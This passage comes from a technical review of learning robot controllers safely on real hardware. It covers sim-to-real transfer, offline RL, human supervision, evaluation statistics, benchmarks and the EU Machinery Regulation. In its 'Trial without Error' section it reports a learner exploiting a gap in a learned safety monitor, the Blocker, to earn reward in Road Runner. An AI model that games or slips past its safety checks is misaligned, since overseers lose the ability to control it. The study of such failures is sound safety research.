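where D is the distance between the real robot's next state and the prediction of the worst simulator (both are probability distributions), and L_C limits how fast the expected future cost changes from one state to another. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 99 × L_C, so even small errors in the simulator call for a large penalty. Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot, which is why SPiDR uses the variance as a substitute. A second theorem shows that the variance covers D if the real robot is close enough to the simulated ones. Even then, an error term remains that more simulators cannot remove.

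As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a fast remote-controlled car, with five trials per controller, and on a Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten. The quadruped received a safety penalty whenever a joint entered the outermost 25% of its range, because its legs can strike each other there. SPiDR kept the total penalty within the allowed limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. It also earned less reward than SPiDR on the car because it often overshot the target.

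With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier robust method, it followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of pessimism.

The need to choose λ weakens the claim that the controller is safe from its first run on the real robot. On the robot, As and colleagues start with a large λ and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which the designer has to judge from experience with the simulator. Choosing β before the first trial of SafeOpt is much the same problem.

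### What every simulator leaves out

Comparing simulators reveals only the errors that they don't all share. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes training a robot called AIREC to move people from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator held the wheelchair in place, so the controller learned to push hard against it while lowering its load. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. Randomizing friction and weight would not have exposed the problem, because the wheelchair would have been fixed in place in every version. SPiDR's penalty could therefore have stayed small while the robot pushed against the wheelchair.

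The researchers removed the behaviour by enlarging the chair's outline in the simulator, which taught the robot to keep clear of the chair. They also found that the simulated motors followed a simple formula, while the real ones ran a controller whose equations the researchers did not know. The difference between the two grew as the joints moved faster. Separate limits protected the hardware by stopping the robot if it was about to tip over or if a torque or joint error became too large.

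*Physical AI* gives the general rule that a narrow range of simulators can miss real conditions, a broad one wastes the network's capacity, and neither covers contact that the model leaves out. A successful transfer can hide the problem. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a controller may do its task well on the real robot while still relying on a safety assumption that held only in simulation. For example, AIREC could have placed its load correctly many times before a chair tipped.

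Many simulators also leave out damage. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds a measure of it, so that designers can remove harmful episodes from the recordings they use to train controllers. The researchers tested such controllers on a real Franka arm, in tasks that involved shelving a cereal box without toppling fragile objects and pouring water without wetting a laptop. They report improved safety, but they judged it by eye because the simulator's damage measure isn't available for real objects.

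### Testing a new controller on the old one's data

Recordings from a safe controller already running on the robot can provide evidence about whether a new one trained in simulation is safe. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose a test called Dejavu that uses such recordings to assess the new controller before it ever moves the robot. They object that SPiDR's guarantee covers a training procedure and an assumed range of simulators, whereas an owner needs to know whether a particular controller is safe on a particular robot.

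The test works by reweighting. Suppose the old controller turns left at a junction 80% of the time, at a cost of 1, and right 20% of the time, at a cost of 10. The new controller would turn left 40% of the time and right 60%. Each recorded left turn then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each right turn a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average cost is

0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6.4

which is exactly what the new controller would cost. With real recordings this figure is only an estimate, so the test calculates an upper confidence bound. The new controller takes over only if the bound is within the budget. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it does not make the test less reliable.

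Each test carries a small risk of approving an unsafe controller, and over many updates these risks add up. In the simplest version, Tangri and Calliess give the first test half of the total permitted risk, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. The shares never add up to more than the permitted total, however many updates follow.

This method needs a lot of data. The weights multiply over a long trial, so a weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps becomes almost 14,000, and a single recording can dominate the estimate. The test caps the weights, but if the cap takes effect, the estimate can be too low. New controllers must therefore stay close to the old one. Dejavu and SPiDR were both safe in three simulated tasks, and Dejavu earned more reward. On two of the tasks, Dejavu was allowed up to 10 million recorded steps, which would be 69 hours of movement at the HoneyBadger's 40 actions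 a second.

### Learning without leaving the recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller entirely from recorded data. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls it a lower-risk alternative to practice, because the robot doesn't move during training. The risk returns when the robot runs the finished controller.

The main danger is that the network overestimates the reward of an action that the recordings don't contain. For example, the recorded actions in some state might have estimated rewards of 5, 6 and 7, while the network assigns 12 to an action nobody tried. A robot learning by practice would try that action, fail and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has no new data to correct it with, so its controller learns to choose the action. Conservative Q-learning, a well-known offline method, lowers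 the estimated reward of unrecorded actions. The conservative danger estimate described earlier similarly raises their estimated danger.

Another approach keeps the new controller close to the one that made the recordings. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, give the standard solution to this problem:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(A(a)/b)

A is the action's advantage over the old controller's usual behaviour, as in CPO, and a larger b means more caution. Suppose the old controller chose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the second has an advantage of 1 over the first. The second action's probability rises to 23% with b = 1 and to 94% with b = 0.2. An action with an old probability of zero stays at zero, however high the network estimates its advantage to be.

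Staying close to the recorded data is only as safe as the recordings, which may not match the conditions the robot meets later. Once the robot drifts into a state that no recording covers, it can no longer use that rule to choose what to do.

### SAVED and the surgical robot

*Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) describes SAVED, an early system that used demonstrations to decide where a robot could go. The robot starts with successful but clumsy demonstrations and uses them to train five neural networks that predict its motion. Before each action, it generates many plans and simulates each one several times. It rejects a plan if too many of the simulated runs break a constraint, or if any run ends far from all the states from which the robot has already completed the task. Each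 success adds to these states, so the robot can gradually range farther.

SAVED was tested on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cable-driven arms are imprecise, expensive and delicate. The robot had to trace a figure of eight and perform part of a surgical knot faster than in the demonstrations while staying within 1 cm of the demonstrated path. In the first 50 training iterations, which took about an hour, SAVED succeeded over 75% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the other learning methods. Afterwards, the robot completed the knot task in all 20 attempts, averaging 22 steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

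The robot occasionally left the permitted path while learning. The theory behind SAVED guarantees that it will not, but only if the robot's dynamics are known and the permitted share of violations is set to zero. The tasks also suited the method, because each attempt began in nearly the same place, one arm followed a hand-written program throughout, and the state had fewer than 17 variables. These results are from 2019, and robots now learn harder manipulation tasks from camera images in a similar amount of time.

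### A supervisor who takes over

A person can recognize many dangers that nobody has written down. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied how to use this ability during learning. A person watches every action the learner proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty. Meanwhile, a neural network called the Blocker trains on the person's decisions, and it replaces the person once it is accurate enough.

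"Trial without Error" used Atari games in place of a robot and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After 4.5 hours of human supervision, the Blocker, a program trained to imitate the supervisor's interventions, prevented every catastrophe in two of three games. Without supervision, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

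In the third game, Road Runner, a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, but the learner could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the level. An early Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the learner moved to the top corner of the screen and died there. The Blocker had not learned to recognize danger in that position, and a learner that keeps searching for reward will tend to find such gaps in a learned safety check. After spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, Saunders and colleagues got the death rate down to 1 in 10,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without supervision.

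The Blocker also had to stay in place permanently. When Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking and relied on large penalties, the learner kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%, because it no longer encountered the examples that had taught it to avoid such actions.

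### How much supervision costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic proposal. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 4.4 hours. But once the learner had become cautious, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had it started out that cautious, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Starting from a safer controller therefore makes this kind of supervision more expensive, because the person has to wait longer to see anything go wrong.

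Speed is a harder limit, because a robot that acts 40 times a second takes 32 actions in 0.8 seconds. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down for their supervisors, but a falling robot can't be slowed down. They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, which excludes cases such as a robot already too close to a wall to brake in time.

Robot arms are easier to supervise, because an arm can usually stop where it is without falling. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught arms to assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. A person first gave 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watched the robot practise and took over with a hand controller when it needed correcting. The learning algorithm drew half of each training batch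 from the demonstrations and half from the robot's experience. Most tasks reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The success rate was about twice that of imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and the robot worked 1.8 times faster.

In tasks with contact, the software also limited how hard the robot could push. The motors behaved like a spring pulling the hand towards a target position, and the software limited how far the target could be from the hand. With a hypothetical stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, a steady push could not exceed 10 newtons. The learning controller could then try random movements without pressing hard on anything, even if the human supervisor reacted late.

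A few hours per task is manageable, but teaching 100 tasks this way would take 100 to 250 hours of close attention. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a "human bottleneck" in which fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely people can supervise robots. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that people's corrections were often not the best available actions, so it treats a correction as a hint about where to explore rather than an action the robot must copy.

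*UniIntervene++* (2026) hands most of the supervision to a second learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back. A person remains as a last resort. This saves labour, but the agent, like the Blocker, may not recognize a danger that is missing from its data.

### How large robot policies practise in the real world

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They first learn from human demonstrations, which limits how well they can perform. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly improved them by letting them practise on real robots.

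The best-known example is RECAP, the method of Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence. It begins with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. Each attempt receives a label for success or failure, and an expert may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns from all these data to predict how long the task will still take. Its estimate gets worse at the moment of a mistake, which shows which actions were to blame.
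3. The model trains on every recorded action, good and bad, with an extra input that marks whether the action was an improvement. When the robot runs again, this input is set to "improvement".

On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for a factory.

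Failures continued at half the earlier rate, and the method depends on them. Most probably ruin no more than a drink or a cardboard box. Damage stays limited because the model starts from competent human movements, the training keeps it close to them, and an expert can step in. But the reward depends only on the outcome of the attempt, so it doesn't distinguish a shirt left unfolded from a cup of hot coffee knocked off the table. Amin and colleagues set no separate limit on dangerous events.

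Some 2026 systems limit how freely the robot can explore. *BEE* (2026) argues that free exploration is impractical on real robots. It leaves the large model unchanged and learns small adjustments to its actions. A separate network predicts how a person would correct each proposed action and how much those corrections would vary. The robot must stay close to the corrections when they agree closely, but it can search for better actions when they vary. BEE averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

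A safety filter can protect such a model too, but it introduces a problem of its own. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, found that a filter's corrections push the robot into positions that its demonstrations never covered, where the model no longer knows how to continue. They recorded more varied ways of completing each task, without increasing the total amount of data. The rate at which the robot finished safely rose from 0% to as much as 90%. (CBF-RL deals with a related mismatch by training with the filter.)

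*SafeLoop* (2026) predicts when a hazard is developing and moves the robot back to an earlier safe position, where the model tries again. On three real tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), it reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate. Going back works for these tasks because little has changed when the arm retreats, but it can't reverse outcomes such as spilled water.

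### Robots built to survive their mistakes

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, wants robots to learn mainly from their own experience, including their failures. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes his argument that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator or learner, so a robot has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it operates. The wheelchair in AIREC's simulator supports this view, because one push against a real chair would have corrected an error that no amount of simulated practice could reveal.

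On September 1, 2026, a team led by Sutton and the tactile-sensor company Tashan Technology opened a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing to try this approach. Global Times (2026) reported that when a robot there walks into a wall, it records the collision and adjusts its next attempt. Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute, said of such a robot, "If it can't make a mistake, then it can't learn." De Asis said the immediate bottleneck is hardware, because the robots must withstand their mistakes. A small spider-like robot learned to move forward in about 40 minutes without prior knowledge. De Asis called this a narrow task and said a humanoid has far more to learn, including balance and temperature control.

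The approach is sound where a failure is inexpensive and reversible and harms nobody else. Bumps, dropped objects and falls by light robots meet these conditions. Crash constraints suit some tuning tasks for the same reason. Size makes a large difference in falls. A 1 kg robot whose body drops 10 cm hits the floor with about 1 joule of energy, while a 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 470 joules.

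Learning from failure cannot work when the failure destroys the robot, because there is no next attempt, and it is not acceptable when the failure injures people. The Pong experiment suggests that one failure might not be enough to learn from, since the learner forgot the penalty and tried the forbidden action again. Global Times also quotes Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who expects that robots could eventually share their experience through common models. Many robots could then learn from one robot's bad fall, but sharing would not prevent that first fall.

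The kindergarten also relies on prior knowledge, because its designers decided how strong the robots could be and what they could reach. Those choices no longer protect anyone once a robot leaves, and De Asis wants robots to keep learning after deployment. In a home, the designer could let the robot drop laundry and bump into the sofa, but would still need a hard limit on its force and a filter that keeps it from knocking over a child.

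## How to measure whether learning was safe

Robots that "learned safely" can have very different histories. The table gives invented records for three robots that were supposed to learn to walk.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in 100 tests after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls during learning | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Times a person caught it | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Training time | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
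| Final speed | 0.8 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0 m/s |

All three robots were equally safe in their final tests, but Robot A fell 14 times while learning, Robot B would probably have fallen far more often without a person beside it, and Robot C learned to stand still. An evaluation therefore has to report failures during and after learning, human interventions, resets, robot time and performance together.

The count of failures should start with the robot's first movement. Some results described earlier leave out the initial data collection, such as ActSafe's first 200,000 steps. The count should also include crashes during tuning, because an engineer with a different robot may have to repeat them. Severity matters too. For tasks with contact, Zhang and colleagues call for standard measures of force and violations.

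Performance during learning needs its own measure. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measures it by regret, which is the total amount by which the episodes' rewards fall short of the best controller's, divided by the best controller's reward per episode. A robot that earns half the best reward for 200 episodes and then matches it has a regret of 100, the same as if it had earned nothing for 100 episodes.

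Averages can hide the worst results. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a Lagrangian method on six running tasks. Its cost averaged 0.98 times the limit across the six, which looks safe, but was 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid. An average over the episodes of a single task can hide bad episodes in the same way, so a report should include results for the worst tenth of episodes and for the single worst one.

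### What a clean record proves

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table applies this formula to clean records from earlier sections and to two hypothetical ones.

| Record | Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
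|---|---|---|
| 60 kg quadruped learning to walk | 5 | 45% |
| Go1 quadruped trained with SPiDR | 10 | 26% |
| Surgical robot after training with SAVED | 20 | 14% |
| Quadrotor tuned by safe Bayesian optimization | 30 | 9.5% |
| Hypothetical | 100 | 3.0% |
| Hypothetical | 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that researchers can often run only 10 to 60 trials when testing robot arms. Even after 60 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 4.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, which is 21 hours of movement at 25 seconds per trial, plus resets. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. Even a robot that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

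Papers calculate these limits in slightly different ways. For an event that never happens in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an upper limit of 28% instead of 26% because it uses an approximate two-sided interval. Either figure is fine if the paper explains which method it used.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low average cost than it seems. Suppose an episode can cost up to 1,000, and a controller completes 128 test episodes at zero cost. One episode in 43 could still cost the full 1,000, making the true average about 23, only just within a budget of 25.

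Comparing two controllers takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per controller. By the same formula, distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that establishing a difference can take only 18 trials with a continuous score, compared with 80 pass-or-fail trials. For safety, the score could be the peak force or the smallest distance to an obstacle. But a robot that usually keeps a larger distance may still crash more often if its crashes have a different cause, such as a sensor fault.

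These figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose 100 clean trials come from ten sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between trials in the same session. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which leaves the equivalent of 27 independent trials and raises the upper limit from 3% to 10.5%. Repeating a test on one floor also reveals little about other floors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials.

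### When the controller changes between trials

During learning, each trial may use a different controller with its own probability of failure. If 100 learning trials pass without a failure, the 3% limit applies roughly to the average of those probabilities, not to each controller. Ninety-nine controllers could have been safe while one had a 90% chance of crashing but happened not to. These results also put no limit on the risk of trial 101, which will use a new controller.

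To judge whether a robot can learn a task without failing, its owner needs to treat a complete learning run as one trial. By that standard, there is little evidence from hardware. SOOPER's race car kept to its cost budget in five training runs, so the chance that a new run would break the budget could still be as high as 45%. For the sampling method of Vignola and colleagues, which had three hardware runs, the chance of failure could be as high as 63%.

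A proof can fill this gap because it covers every controller the algorithm might choose, including those nobody has run. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If an engineer is 95% sure of the assumptions, and the proof limits the probability of failure to 0.1% when they hold, the overall probability could still be 0.95 × 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. Making the proof's limit stricter would hardly change this figure. According to Brunke and colleagues, checking such assumptions before a robot operates is an open challenge.

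### Testing the confidence bounds

Many of the proofs assume that the learned model's confidence bounds contain the truth. Engineers can test this with data the robot collects anyway. Before each trial, the software saves its predictions and their standard deviations. Afterwards, it counts how many measurements fell within the bounds. With β = 2 and bell-shaped errors, about 95% should. (The standard deviation has to include sensor noise, because the measurements do.)

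The overall percentage can be misleading. The table gives an invented test of 500 predictions.

| Where the robot was | Predictions | Within the bounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near earlier data | 450 | 446 | 99% |
| In unfamiliar states | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 476 | 95% |

The model looks well calibrated overall, but it is badly overconfident in unfamiliar states, where a learning robot most needs reliable bounds. Engineers should therefore report calibration separately for familiar and unfamiliar states. They should also report the width of the bounds, because a model can pass a calibration test with bounds so wide that no action would count as safe. Similarly, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) points out that an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true success rate but provides little insight.

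The test should also cover as many steps as the robot plans ahead. A steady drift, like the one from the bent axle described earlier, can stay within the one-step bounds at every step and still leave the robot far outside the bounds predicted for step 100.

Tests of this kind can find violations of a theorem's assumption but can't fully confirm it, because the bounds have to hold at every input and throughout learning.

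### Changing the robot on purpose

A designer can also test the assumptions behind the safety case by changing the robot's mass, friction or delays. If the safety case assumes a payload of up to 2 kg, tests at 2 kg check that claim, and tests at 2.5 kg show whether exceeding the limit slightly reduces performance or causes a crash. Such tests are best run in simulation first.

Brunke and colleagues tested two controllers on a simulated quadrotor, starting both with a model that overstated its mass and moment of inertia by 50%. The controller that used this model unchanged soon broke a position limit. The other corrected the model with a Gaussian process, using 80 seconds of data, and stayed within the limit.

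A controller that copes with one kind of change may not cope with another. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) found that a cart-pole controller trained against hostile disturbances to its motor commands handled noisy commands well but was less robust to a different pole length. Controllers that used a physical model were less affected by the pole length but had no advantage against noise.

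Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed the actions or observations of four simulated robots by up to 20 steps, and performance fell as the delay grew. Rewards could be delayed much longer, to about 100 steps on most tasks, before performance dropped significantly. This makes sense because a robot that gets its observations late is reacting to a situation that has already changed, while a late reward only slows learning.

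*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends reporting the worst reward over a range of such changes, along with the number of violations of each safety constraint. Reporting the highest number of violations over the same range would be just as useful.

### Three test suites

Common test suites let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Safety-Gymnasium is the most widely used of the three in the table.

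| Suite | Robots and tasks | What counts as a violation | Distance from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Simple vehicles, walking robots and robot hands that reach goals, push boxes, run or throw and catch a ball | Entering a hazard, hitting an obstacle, speeding or bending a finger too far, usually added up over an episode | Simulation only, mostly with simplified robots |
| safe-control-gym | Cart-pole, and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions, which balance or follow a path | Exceeding any limit the designer sets on the state or motor command, checked at every step | Simulation only, with realistic but small systems and adjustable mass, noise and disturbances |
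| Real-World RL suite | Cart-pole, two-legged walker, quadruped and humanoid that swing up a pole or walk | Exceeding limits on position, joint speed or foot force, or falling, counted separately for each limit | Simulation only, with simplified robots but realistic delays, noise and changing friction |

Violations in different suites are not equivalent. Safety-Gymnasium's hand tasks, for example, limit a finger joint to 10 degrees either way, though it can move 20, so exceeding the limit would not necessarily damage a real hand. The Real-World RL suite's limits on falls and foot forces are closer to what might break a robot. However, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two algorithms that ignored these limits, so their violation counts measure how dangerous ordinary learning is, not how well safe methods work.

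safe-control-gym also supplies the equations of motion, so it can compare methods that use a physical model with methods that don't. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, predictive control with a Gaussian process reached its best performance with a tenth or less of the data that two model-free algorithms needed. They attribute this largely to the reasonable model it started with. A fair comparison therefore has to state what each method knew beforehand.

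The same algorithm can behave differently in different software. Ji and colleagues compared two versions of FOCOPS, a method for keeping expected cost within a budget, on a task in which a car presses buttons. The original version's cost was 6.02 times the limit, and it earned 53% of the reward of an algorithm that ignored costs. Their own version's cost was 1.21 times the limit, but it earned only 4% of the reward.

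None of the suites shows that a method is safe on a real robot. Ji and colleagues leave transfer to physical robots for future work, and Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold expect that transfer to bring further difficulties in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (2020). Stenger and colleagues found no standard tests for tuning controller settings and have started a suite called TuneControl.

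### Eight algorithms under one protocol

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues ran one of the largest recent comparisons in *CRAX* (2026). They trained eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each and a cost budget of 25. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. An algorithm wins a combination if it earns the highest reward while keeping its average cost within the budget.

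| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Final controller within budget | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjustable penalty (Lagrangian) | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian with the correction by Stooke and colleagues | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the robot how much budget remains | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
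| FOCOPS | Limits how much each update changes the controller | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

PPOLag was the safest but rarely earned a high reward, while P3O won most often but exceeded the budget in more than a quarter of the combinations.

These figures describe only the final controllers. For four of the algorithms, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average overshoot during training:

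overshoot = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

where C is the current controller's average cost and d is the budget. If the cost is 75 for the first quarter of training and 20 afterwards, the overshoot is 0.25 × (75 − 25)/25 = 0.5.

On a task in which a humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit, all four algorithms finished within the budget for violations, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. Only FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout, and it barely learned to run. A table of final results would show neither P3O's overshoot nor that only FOCOPS stayed within the budget.

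The study also shows how easily a comparison based on a few training runs or one choice of settings can mislead. With three runs per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval extended on average about 40% of the score either way, compared with 22% for five runs. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have such similar scores that the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. On a pushing task, changing one general learning setting raised the rewards of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

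Each run took 500 million steps, which would be 145 days of movement at the HoneyBadger's 40 actions a second. Tomilin and colleagues did not include methods that learn a dynamics model, so the comparison leaves out SOOPER and the other data-efficient methods that are better suited to learning on hardware.

### Standards and law

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application and surroundings. Part 2 now includes the guidance on contact between robots and people that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. The standard does not cover household humanoids.

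The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 20, 2027, explicitly covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended changes after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

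An independent body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. This requirement would probably cover a learned danger estimate that keeps updating and that a robot relies on to stop before it hits someone, but it might not cover a learning controller whose force is capped by a separate, fixed limit.

Safety functions on industrial robots often have to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Confirming this by counting failures would take about 3 million failure-free hours of operation, or 342 years. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the design and the known failure rates of its components, but a neural network that keeps changing has no known failure rate.
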